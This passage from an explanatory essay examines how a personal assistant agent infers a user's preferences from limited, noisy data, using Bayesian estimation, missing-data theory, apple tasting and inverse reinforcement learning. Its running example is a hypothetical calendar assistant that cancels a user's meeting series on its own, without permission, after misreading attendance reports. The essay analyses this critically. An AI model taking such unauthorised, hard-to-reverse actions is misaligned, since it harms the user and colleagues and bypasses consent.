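# Learning a user's preferences from limited, noisy data, and the risk of acting on a wrong model of the user

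## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

A personal assistant agent is a program that carries out tasks for one user and adapts to that user over time. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to write, plan and operate other software. Users state some of their wishes, and the agent has to infer the rest from what they do. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, call the stated wishes explicit preferences and the inferred ones implicit. They note that explicit preferences are informative but scarce, which is why developers so often rely on inference. The data for that inference are usually limited and sometimes wrong, and an agent with access to a calendar, a mailbox or a credit card can act on the result before anyone checks it.

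Suppose a calendar assistant's user runs a team meeting every Monday. The user joined the last four meetings by phone, so the assistant has no record of the user attending. It infers that the user never attends and therefore doesn't want the meeting, and it cancels the whole series.

The assistant recorded an event, inferred a habit from the record, inferred a preference from the habit, and acted on that preference. None of these steps looks absurd on its own, and a human secretary in the first week of the job might take the first two or three, but each step can introduce a different error.

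### From a phone call to a cancelled meeting

The assistant knows about the meetings only through an attendance report, which can omit or mislabel people who were present. *Observation noise* is the gap between what happened and what the assistant's data record. In the example, the user attended four meetings, but a recording error left four blanks next to their name.

Such gaps are common. Google's *Track attendance & view Live stream report* explains that the report for a Google Meet session lists people who call in by some digits of their phone number, and people who join from a meeting room by the room's name. An assistant that searches the report for its user's name will miss the user in both cases. Microsoft's meeting software, Teams, lets people hide their identity in attendance reports. According to Microsoft's list of known limitations, the reports also omit view-only attendees and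 anyone who waited in the lobby without getting in. Microsoft's *pstn callers shown with same call in number* explains that the meeting roster shows several callers as one when their numbers are masked as a single number. Teams reports can also overstate attendance, because they keep counting a participant who is on hold.

Errors in the data can be systematic, so the word "noise" is a little misleading here, because it suggests random errors that average out with more data. If a user phones in every Monday and the report leaves them out each time, more reports will only repeat the error.

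Suppose the reports were right and the user did miss four Monday meetings. A *habit* is a regularity in what the user does, whatever the reason for it. "Never attends" claims a habit covering Mondays in general, but the assistant has evidence from only four. The user may have been ill, on holiday, or finishing a project. Inferring a lasting pattern from a short run of cases is a generalisation error.

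An assistant's *prior* is the probability it gives a hypothesis before taking new data into account, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. A sensible prior for the hypothesis that the user does not attend on Mondays would be low, since the user set up the meeting and presumably had a use for it. Four blanks raise the probability, but how far they should raise it depends on how often a report misses somebody who was there. An assistant that treats every report as accurate has in effect set that rate to zero. It can then be confident and mistaken even if it reasons soundly from the data, because its assumption about where the data came from is false.

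The conclusion is then stored in the *user model*, which is what the assistant believes about its user's habits, wishes and circumstances. "Never attends the Monday meeting" may be stored alongside correct entries about the user's time zone and working hours. User models take several forms, and Xu and colleagues describe both structured lists of attributes and summaries in ordinary language. A summary in ordinary language can easily omit how uncertain the inference was. Posteriors of 70 per cent and 99 per cent may both be recorded as the same short sentence, and software that reads the sentence later cannot distinguish between them.

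A *preference* is what the user wants, which may differ from what the user does. Even a user who really does have a habit of missing a recurring meeting may not want it cancelled. They may have a conflicting appointment and much prefer to be at the meeting, or they may have handed the chair to a colleague and be glad that it runs without them. Cancelling the series would be wrong in both cases, but the attendance data would look the same if the user thought the meeting was a waste of time. Mistaking a habit for a preference is an interpretation error.

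Some developers expect this error. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that learns from watching its user. The instructions to its language model include a rule against treating a recurring application or task as a preference, though the model may not always follow it. *iPrefBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a mobile phone, relies on a related distinction. An agent can infer lasting tastes and routines from the record of what a user has done, but it has to ask about any present circumstances it needs to know, because the record does not contain them. In the calendar case, a long record might well show that the user likes short meetings, but not that the user has a train to catch this Monday.

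The label matters because software treats facts and preferences differently. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one session to the next, describes a fact as evidence for the agent to reason over and a preference as a standing instruction for it to apply. An assistant that files "absent on four Mondays" as a fact can still weigh it against other facts, but once it files "does not want the Monday meeting" as a preference, it acts on that entry without weighing it further.

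Even if the user did miss the meetings, does so regularly, and would be happy never to sit through another one, that does not mean the assistant may cancel the series. The user might want to talk to the team first, or might be running the meeting because a manager asked for it. *Permission* is the user's consent to a kind of action, and a preference alone is not consent. An *autonomous action* is one that the assistant takes without the user's approval at that moment. Cancelling the series was an autonomous action taken without permission, which is an authorisation error.

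Autonomy and permission are independent. If the user has told the assistant to decline every invitation for a Friday evening, each refusal it sends is autonomous and also has the user's permission.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, make the same point about shopping. Their example is an agent that knows a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. The sneaker is an excellent match, but whether the agent should buy it unasked also depends on factors such as how good the product information is, whether the shopper can return it, how the price compares with what they normally pay, and whether the purchase is urgent. The paper also distinguishes permission from technical access. An agent with the shopper's card details can pay, just as the calendar assistant can delete events, but being able to do these things doesn't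 mean the user would allow them. *Voice Agents* (2026) treats writing down a preference, retrieving it later and acting on it as three separate decisions. This distinction is useful because a user who is happy for the assistant to take notes on their Mondays has not necessarily agreed to let it retrieve those notes or act on them.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission should be a hard limit on what an assistant does. The agent's beliefs about the user change with every observation, while a separate record of permissions changes only when the user verifiably gives consent, alters its scope or withdraws it. The paper rejects treating a missing permission as one drawback among others, because a large enough expected benefit could then outweigh it. The running example shows why that is a serious worry, since the assistant's confidence was misplaced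 and a limit that yielded to confidence would have failed.

A drawback of the hard limit is that the assistant will sometimes ask, or do nothing, when the user would gladly have said yes. Shimizu and colleagues point out that an agent that confirms every purchase returns the work of oversight to the person it was meant to relieve. Users can reduce that burden by giving permission in advance for whole classes of action, but then somebody has to decide how broad the classes are.

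A perfect attendance log would have saved this meeting, but it would not have helped the user with a clashing appointment or the one who wanted to tell the team in person. Better data fixes the first step and helps with the second. The third and fourth steps depend on the user's reasons and consent, which attendance data does not contain.

### Recommending and acting

Suppose the assistant had held the same false belief but had first asked the user, "It looks like you've missed the last four Monday meetings. Should I cancel the series?" The user would have said no, perhaps mentioned the phone, and settled the matter within a minute. The guess would have been just as wrong, but the user could have corrected it before the assistant acted, and the assistant could have used the reply to correct its user model.

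Tang and colleagues distinguish between an agent staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation. A wrong guess when assisting still interrupts the user, and a user who has come to rely on the assistant may approve a bad suggestion without reading it. If the user does read it, though, the harm usually ends when they reject it.

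The cancellation had no such stopping point, and it affected colleagues who had never agreed to have an assistant guess on their behalf. When the creator of an event deletes it, the event disappears from the calendars of everyone invited, according to Google's *Delete an event*. When a guest removes the same event, Google Calendar only notifies the organiser that the guest has declined. The same false belief and nearly the same click therefore have quite different consequences depending on who owns the meeting. In Outlook, too, only the organiser can cancel a meeting, and the agenda, notes and attachments are lost with it, according to Microsoft's *Cancel a meeting*. Some colleagues will have booked something else into the free hour before the user notices.

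The cancellation can be hard to undo. Google keeps most deleted events for 30 days, but deleting a recurring meeting with the option "This and following events" removes those events permanently. Even when an event can be restored, the guests have to reply to the invitation again, and someone else may have booked the room. Restoring the event also doesn't help if the meeting should already have taken place. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how soon someone finds the mistake.

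The action can also make the mistake harder to find. After a wrong recommendation, the meetings continue and may provide more evidence. After the cancellation, there are no more Monday meetings, so no later report can show the user attending one. If the user is slow to complain, an assistant that treats silence as approval may become more confident that it was right.

An assistant's options can be ranked by how much it does on its own. For purchases, Shimizu and colleagues rank them from least to most: recommending, shortlisting, filling the cart, going to checkout and buying. For a calendar, the steps might be mentioning the absences, drafting a message to the team, cancelling one meeting and cancelling them all. Four blank reports may be enough evidence to mention the absences but far too little to cancel every meeting. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe had already met this difficulty with the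 Electric Elves, agents that rescheduled meetings for a research group. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), they report that their first, rigid method of choosing between acting and handing the decision to the user failed badly.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions, for instance how far four blank reports should shift a belief if one report in ten misses a caller, but not whether those assumptions fit real users. In a controlled test, they change one thing, such as whether the shopper can return the shoes, and hold the rest fixed, so that they can attribute a change in the agent's behaviour to it. Invented cases are a poor guide to how often something happens in ordinary use, though, so Shimizu and colleagues draw conclusions from theirs about the direction of an effect and not about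 real-world rates. Tang and colleagues also argue that accurate classification of stored examples does not by itself predict that a deployed agent will benefit its users. By observing deployed systems and the people who use them, researchers can discover things that nobody had thought to test. Scerri and colleagues, for example, learned from putting their agents into daily use that people sometimes wanted to overrule the agents' reasoning about who should decide. However, researchers can seldom compare the results with the same office without the agents, which makes causes hard to establish.

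## What a handful of observations can and cannot show

Concluding "never attends" from four blank reports means estimating from a very small sample. Let $p$ be the probability that the user attends any given Monday meeting. Suppose that the reports are accurate, that $p$ is the same every week, and that missing one meeting does not change the chance of missing the next. The user attended none of the four meetings, so the observed frequency is 0. But someone who attends half the time has a one in sixteen chance of missing all four, so a frequency of 0 is weak evidence that $p$ is 0.

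### None out of four

A better estimate starts from a prior for $p$. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the user attends with probability $p$, the probability of four absences is $(1-p)^4$. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by this probability and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives a posterior density of $5(1-p)^4$.

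This curve belongs to the Beta family. A Beta$(a, b)$ distribution has a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains that updating takes only addition, so after $r$ attendances in $n$ meetings, Beta$(a, b)$ becomes Beta$(a+r, b+n-r)$. Four absences therefore turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(1, 5), which has a mean of 1/6. On these assumptions, the user has about a 17 per cent chance of attending next Monday.

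For a record of $r$ attendances in $n$ observations, the uniform prior gives an estimate of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ for the probability of attendance. This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century while working on the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary attendance and one imaginary absence to the record before calculating the frequency.

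The mean does not show how uncertain the estimate is. Under Beta(1, 5), the probability that $p$ exceeds some value $x$ is $(1-x)^5$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $x = 1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or about 0.45, so there is still a one in twenty chance that the user attends more than 45 per cent of the meetings. After three months and twelve absences, the posterior is Beta(1, 13), with a mean of about 0.07 and a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.21, which is still compatible with a user who comes to one meeting in five.

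Doctors use a shortcut for the same problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the rule for a complication that has not occurred in $n$ patients. If $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With a uniform prior, the shortcut becomes $3/(n+1)$. It works poorly for very short records, giving 0.60 for four meetings when the exact bound is 0.45. For twelve meetings it gives 0.23, and the exact bound is 0.21.

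Winkler and colleagues show that a neutral prior is hard to find when the count is zero. Statisticians use several priors to express ignorance, including the uniform prior. The choice between them makes little difference with most data, but it can matter a lot here. One common alternative to the uniform prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a mean of 0.10 and an upper bound of 0.36 after four absences.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever is already known. In their example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none had suffered a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8 per cent. But the older agent was known to cause such reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowered the bound to 0.11 per cent. The calendar assistant also has background knowledge, since it can see that the user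 created the meeting. A prior of Beta(8, 2), centred on 80 per cent attendance and worth ten meetings of evidence, gives an estimate of 57 per cent after four absences. The same four reports therefore support estimates of 10, 17 or 57 per cent, depending on the prior. After forty absences the three estimates would be 1, 2 and 16 per cent, so they gradually converge as data accumulates.

### Blanks that are not absences

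All of this assumed that a blank means an absence. Suppose instead that the assistant considers three hypotheses: the user attends 90 per cent of meetings and the report always logs them, the user never attends, or the user joins by phone and the report never logs them. It gives these hypotheses illustrative prior probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

A regular attendee whose attendance is logged has a blank one week in ten, so the probability of four blanks in a row is $0.1^4$, or 0.0001. Under either of the other two hypotheses, four blanks are certain. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gives to four blanks yields 0.00008, 0.15 and 0.05, and dividing each product by their sum gives the posteriors.

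| | Regular attendee, logged | Never attends | Attends by phone, never logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After 4 blanks | 0.0004 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After 40 blanks | practically 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After 4 blanks, without the phone hypothesis | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | – |

Four blanks nearly rule out the logged attendee. They don't help to separate the other two hypotheses, whose odds stay at three to one from before the first report to after the fortieth. If the assistant never considered the phone, the last row applies, and it is 99.95 per cent sure of something false even though its arithmetic is correct, as it is in every row.

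Winkler and colleagues describe a similar jump to certainty. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Anyone who assumed the test never gave false positives because it had not yet given one would have been certain that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which made the probability about 5 per cent. An assistant that treats its attendance reports as complete makes the same mistake.

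The 0.0004 for the logged attendee is also less reliable than it looks, because it treats the four Mondays as independent, and illness and holidays often cover several meetings at once. If there was a 5 per cent chance that a regular attendee was away for the whole month, the logged-attendee hypothesis still has a posterior of about 0.17 after four blanks. Waiting would help here, since few people are ill or on holiday for forty weeks.

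Waiting for thirty-six more blanks wouldn't help show whether the user phones in, but a different kind of evidence could. Suppose the report lists an unidentified caller, and that such a caller appears in 90 per cent of meetings if the user phones in and in 30 per cent if not. One sighting changes the odds that the user phones in from three to one against to even, and a second, if independent of the first, makes them three to one in favour.

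Ecologists face the same problem when surveyors miss animals that are present. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014) point out in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* that researchers who ignore missed detections are estimating the probability that a species is present multiplied by the probability of detecting it. In their simulations, a species present at 40 per cent of sites and fairly easy to detect could give the same naive estimate as one present at 80 per cent of sites and hard to detect. For the calendar, the equivalent estimate is the probability that the user attends an event multiplied by the probability that they log it, which is zero if either probability is zero.

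Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly had argued that ignoring detection can be better than adjusting for it. In their reply, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues concede that the adjusted estimate is less precise, and that in some small samples its total error is larger. But they argue that researchers cannot tell from the data whether a given survey is one of those cases, so anyone who skips the adjustment doesn't know how large the bias is. The same seems true of the calendar, where the adjusted answer (probably absent, possibly on the phone) is vaguer but much safer.

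Adjusting needs suitable data, though. *The Bees among Us*, a survey of solitary bees, explains that researchers can estimate a detection rate when they visit repeatedly and find the species on some visits but not others. They can't estimate it from a record of only blanks. An assistant might get the necessary mix of detections and blanks by comparing two records of the same meeting, such as the attendance report and the chat.

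### Why more data may not help

A *misspecified model* is one whose set of hypotheses leaves out the true one. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the use of Bayes' rule with such models. When a model is correctly specified, the posterior normally concentrates on the truth as data accumulates, and the influence of the prior fades. Under misspecification, it concentrates on the available hypothesis that best approximates the source of the data, meaning the one that gives the observations the highest average log-probability. Because the posterior still narrows, it misrepresents the remaining uncertainty, and collecting more data generally doesn't fix this.

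More data can make an estimate worse when the model excludes the true value. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) gives the example of a coin and a model that allows only two values for its bias, 0.3 and 0.6, neither of them correct. After a few tosses, the posterior probability is spread over both values, and the average estimate is close to the truth. After many tosses, nearly all the probability is on 0.6, and the estimate is further off. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) shows that the value the data end up favouring can also be arbitrary. If a model allows only 0.2 and 0.8 and the truth is close to one half, both values are about equally wrong, but chance patterns in the data can still give one of them a much higher posterior probability.

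Jewson describes one remedy, raising the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each observation has less weight. With a power of one half, the two-hypothesis assistant would be about 95 per cent sure of non-attendance after four blanks instead of 99.95 per cent. By the fortieth blank it would again be practically certain. In this example, giving the evidence less weight delays near-certainty, which is useful if the assistant uses the delay to find out more.

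According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), analysts should assume that their models are false and check whether the errors matter, because updating alone will only find the best approximation among the models considered. The false model "never attends" would pass an obvious check, comparing its predictions with the data. It fits the data perfectly because it predicts a blank every week and every week is blank. The assistant would have to test a prediction about something else, for instance that a person who skips a meeting won't send round its action points an hour later.

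It could also reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't thought of. Leaving a hypothesis out gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule. The phone hypothesis in the table would have worked equally well under the label "attends, but for some reason leaves no trace". The amount of caution depends on how much probability is reserved. With 5 per cent, confidence in non-attendance levels off at 0.75, and with 1 per cent, at about 0.94. Blank reports provide no evidence about which figure is better.

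A large sample can be less accurate than a small one if it is biased. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4 points. The official counts also contained errors, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming the counts were off by 5 or 10 per cent.

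"Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake" expresses the error of a survey average as the product of three factors. The first is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it, the second is $\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$ for $n$ responses from a population of $N$, and the third is how much answers vary. In a large population, even a tiny correlation can cause a large error, because the second factor shrinks slowly as responses are added. In April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people, although its reported margin of error was minuscule. By analogy, an assistant might learn more about a user by asking about a few randomly chosen days than from years of reports that leave out certain kinds of cases.

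### Data missing for a reason

What an assistant can do about gaps in a record depends on why they are there. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) uses a standard classification. If the meeting software loses one report in ten through random crashes, the data is missing completely at random, and the surviving reports are a fair sample. If it loses reports only in weeks when the calendar shows the user travelling, the data is missing at random, a technical term meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on something the assistant can see and allow for. If it loses the user's name only when the user attends by phone, the gap depends on the missing fact itself. The data is then not missing at random, and ignoring the reason for the gaps biases the estimate.

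The calendar assistant makes things worse by filling every gap with the same answer, "absent".

Marlin and colleagues tested whether listeners' opinions of songs affected which ones they rated on an internet radio service. In a survey of 5,400 listeners, 64.85 per cent said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94 per cent said they very often rated songs they loved, against 37 per cent for songs they felt neutral about. The researchers then asked the listeners to rate songs chosen at random, and the share of high ratings was far lower than among songs they had chosen to rate. Software that learned only from the voluntary ratings would have overestimated how much people liked the average song.

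Adding an explicit model of why ratings were missing improved predictions on the random songs. Marlin and colleagues note that a full correction would require knowing the true reason each rating was missing, and they settle for a model that captures some main features of the process that left ratings missing. They also had ratings of random songs to test against, which an assistant that only observes its user would lack unless it asked for them.

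### Changing habits and rare exceptions

The calculations so far also assumed that $p$ stays constant. Suppose an accurate log shows that the user attended forty Monday meetings in a row and then missed the next four. If the assistant counts all forty-four equally, the rule of succession gives an 89 per cent chance of attendance next week. If it counts only the last four, the chance is 17 per cent. A common compromise is to give each observation 90 per cent of the weight of the one after it, which yields about 63 per cent. The right choice depends on how quickly this user's habits tend to change, and a single run of four absences provides little evidence about that.

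Giving old data less weight lets the estimate follow a new habit, but leaves it nearly as uncertain as one from a short record. With the 90 per cent weighting, the record never carries more weight than ten recent meetings, however long the user keeps the assistant.

Some tests in *iPrefBench* involve a change in the user's preferences. In one, a simulated user has mostly booked window seats but has consistently chosen aisle seats in recent months, and the agent should go by the recent choices. On these tests, agents matched the user's wishes less often than on the benchmark as a whole, but their ability to carry out the actions showed no comparable decline. There were only ten such tests, and human reviewers had edited the records where necessary so that they supported a clear answer, which does not happen with real records.

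On the same benchmark, more history soon stopped helping. When one model, Qwen3.8-27B, received the fifty most relevant events, its score on details that could be inferred from past events rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Providing the full history of 3,051 events did not raise it further. Scores on details that only the user could supply barely changed.

Exceptions to a habit can mislead the assistant even when the user's preferences don't change. Suppose the user skips the weekly Monday meeting but always attends the team's yearly review, which takes place in the same slot. After fifty-one absences, the rule of succession gives a 2 per cent chance of attendance. That is reasonable for an ordinary Monday but far too low for the review, because the assistant has estimated one rate for two kinds of meeting. Even if it counted reviews separately, it would get only one observation a year, and after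 three years of perfect attendance its estimate for the next review would be only 80 per cent.

*Deep Personalization* instructs its model to preserve important exceptions when it condenses its notes into a short profile. This guards against losing exceptions already in the notes, but it can't help in the first year, before a review has taken place.

### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

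Learning theorists call situations like the cancelled series *apple tasting*, because acting on a belief cuts off the evidence that could correct it. In the apple version, a learner inspects apples one at a time, tastes or discards each one, and finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filters as a practical case, since users rarely check the messages a filter has hidden.

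Raman and colleagues worked out how many mistakes this one-sided feedback can cause in the worst case. If exactly one kind of apple is good, a learner that finds out the truth about every apple can make just one mistake, but for a learner that finds out only about the apples it tastes, mistakes grow with the square root of the number of apples, even if the feedback contains no errors. This learner has to keep tasting apples that are probably bad, because it would otherwise never discover the good one.

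The assistant must at least record the cancelled Mondays as missing observations. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) puts a star in place of a label in the learner's history wherever the learner received no feedback. An assistant that counted each cancelled meeting as an absence would go from four absences to twelve in two months, and its upper bound on attendance would fall from 0.45 to 0.21 without any new observations.

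Cancelling some of the meetings would create a milder form of the same bias. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples something twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it isn't. The true average is zero, but about 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative estimate. Ten more samples dilute a lucky start, but after only one more, an unlucky start still makes up two thirds of the evidence. Most rational Bayesian learners also end up too pessimistic, although their errors balance out on average. The bias fades if sampling continues, but cancelling every meeting would prevent that.

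One remedy is to check a random sample of the decisions that would otherwise produce no feedback. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this for a classifier that discovers its mistakes only when it gives one of its two possible answers. Similarly, the calendar assistant could let an occasional Monday meeting go ahead, but this works only if the report would show the user's attendance. If the user phoned in, the report would show another blank, and the assistant would take that as confirmation that it was right.

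### Borrowing from other users

Developers can make up for sparse data on one user with data on many others. If most people attend about 80 per cent of the meetings they organise, the Beta(8, 2) prior from earlier is a sensible starting point for a new user. With this prior, the estimate for a typical user who happens to miss four meetings falls only to 57 per cent.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant built on this principle. Its developers first train it on conversations with many users simulated by a language model, so they don't need real users' private records. This training gives the assistant a general idea of when people welcome an interruption. It then uses feedback from its own user to adjust how much attention it pays to each of five general kinds of preference. How well it suits a particular person at the start depends on whether the simulated users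 included anyone like them.

A pooled prior helps on average but can still be wrong about an individual. Denrell gives an example in which a population's values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation has an error of the same variance. The best estimate after one observation is half the observed value. This estimate has no bias when averaged over the population, but for somebody whose true value is 5, the expected estimate is 2.5. In the calendar example, if a user organises a meeting for others and never attends it, the pooled prior still gives an estimated attendance of 36 per cent after twelve accurate blanks, while the uniform prior gives 7 per cent.

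That kind of error shrinks as accurate reports accumulate, but errors from a pooled prior about how people join meetings don't shrink in the same way. If one user in twenty phones in, 5 per cent is a fair prior for a stranger. For the user who phones in every week, that prior leads to the 25 per cent in the table, and the estimate stays there however many blanks follow. The pooled figure may also be wrong. If the developers estimated it from attendance reports that omit callers, they will have counted the other phone users as people who never attend.

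## Why behaviour does not settle what a user wants

Suppose the attendance log is completely accurate, even for people who join by phone, and it shows that the user missed the last four Monday meetings. The assistant then knows what the user did but not why, and what it should do depends on the reason.

| Why the user was absent | What would help |
|---|---|
| They have no use for the meeting | Offering to cancel it |
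| Another appointment clashes with it | Moving one of the two |
| They keep forgetting | A reminder |
| They were ill | Nothing, until they are back |
| They mean to go, but something more tempting or urgent wins every time | Perhaps a different hour |

When a user keeps missing a recurring meeting, cancelling the series helps only if they have no use for the meeting. A clash may show up in the calendar, and most illnesses end, but users who don't care about the meeting, forget it, or mean to go and never manage to can all leave the same record of missed meetings for months.

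### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. A *reward function* sets the reward by assigning a number to each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. Developers who can't write down what a user wants could, in principle, let a program learn it by watching the user.

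Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would have earned more reward. Even under this assumption, they found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. A function that gives zero to everything always fits, because if nothing matters, no behaviour is better than any other. To choose among the functions that fit, they suggested picking the one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. In the calendar example, this rule would tend to favour "strongly dislikes the meeting" over "hardly cares either way", although the four absences are consistent with both and give no reason to prefer one.

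### The noisy-choice model

People don't always pick the option they like best, so many later methods assume only that they pick better options more often. In the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality or softmax, the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$. Here $U(a)$ is the action's utility, or how much the user values it, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user chooses the better option. The choice is random when $\beta$ is 0, and the user almost always chooses the best option when $\beta$ is very large.

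Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, that attending is worth one unit more to the user than skipping or that it is worth one unit less. The user set up the meeting, so the assistant gives the first hypothesis a prior of 90 per cent. A user who wants the meeting attends with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. Each absence multiplies the odds that the user doesn't want the meeting by $e^{\beta}$, so four absences multiply them by $e^{4\beta}$.

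| $\beta$ | How often a user who wants the meeting attends | Probability, after 4 absences, that the user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |

If $\beta$ is 0.25, the assistant concludes that the user probably wants the meeting, but if $\beta$ is 3, it concludes from the same record and prior that they almost certainly don't.

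The assistant can't learn $\beta$ from the absences alone. Only the product $\beta U$ appears in the formula, so halving $\beta$ and doubling every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The assistant could estimate $\beta$ from other choices where it already knows what the user prefers, but that estimate may not apply here, because someone who never misses a client call may be much less careful about internal meetings.

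The model also treats the absences as independent, so if the user's reminders go to an old phone, the assistant will count every forgotten meeting as new evidence of dislike. After forty absences, even a $\beta$ of 0.25 makes the assistant 99.96 per cent sure that the user doesn't want the meeting.

### Opposite wishes, identical behaviour

An assistant might try to learn both what its user wants and how they make decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the two can't be separated using behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, forgetfulness and bias. The resulting *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the person's action in every possible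 situation. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, which is far more than any assistant knows about its user. The observer must find a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that $p(R) = \pi$.

Every reward function passes this test, because there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. There is also a way to turn any explanation into its opposite. For a planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with a reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

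$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A user who stays away from the Monday meeting may dislike it and be acting sensibly, or may long to attend and always do the opposite of what would get them there. The noisy-choice formula can give both users the same choice probabilities, since $e^{\beta U}$ equals $e^{(-\beta)(-U)}$.

The second user sounds absurd, but the assistant can't rule that user out by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, the most general measure they knew. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long.

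Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can even lead to explanations that nobody would accept. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as they do. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do at each moment. A third is that they hate everything they do and always pick the worst option. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

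Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanations people find reasonable are longer. Such an explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of those buyers' behaviour would have to include that difference. The length of an explanation written as a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

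To escape the result, a developer has to add *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't be learned from observation alone. People seem to rely on such assumptions all the time, since they often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Calling is rational in either case, though the wishes are opposite. Most people could tell which she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they already assume that she isn't trying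 to defeat her own purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that inspecting the procedure by which she decides might also help, if its parts mean what they seem to mean.

Asking the user also depends on an assumption. The reply "please keep the meeting" is itself behaviour, and it reveals a preference only if people generally mean what they say. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, which suggests the theorem matters less in practice than it first appears to. The theorem concerns an observer who assumes almost nothing about people, and nobody builds an assistant like that. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on well-specified problems, and they hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will make it possible to infer preferences.

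Even after ruling out a self-defeating user, the assistant still can't tell whether the user has no use for the meeting or whether they forget it or keep getting distracted. For that, it needs a more detailed account of how people fail to do what they want.

### Users who forget, misjudge and give in

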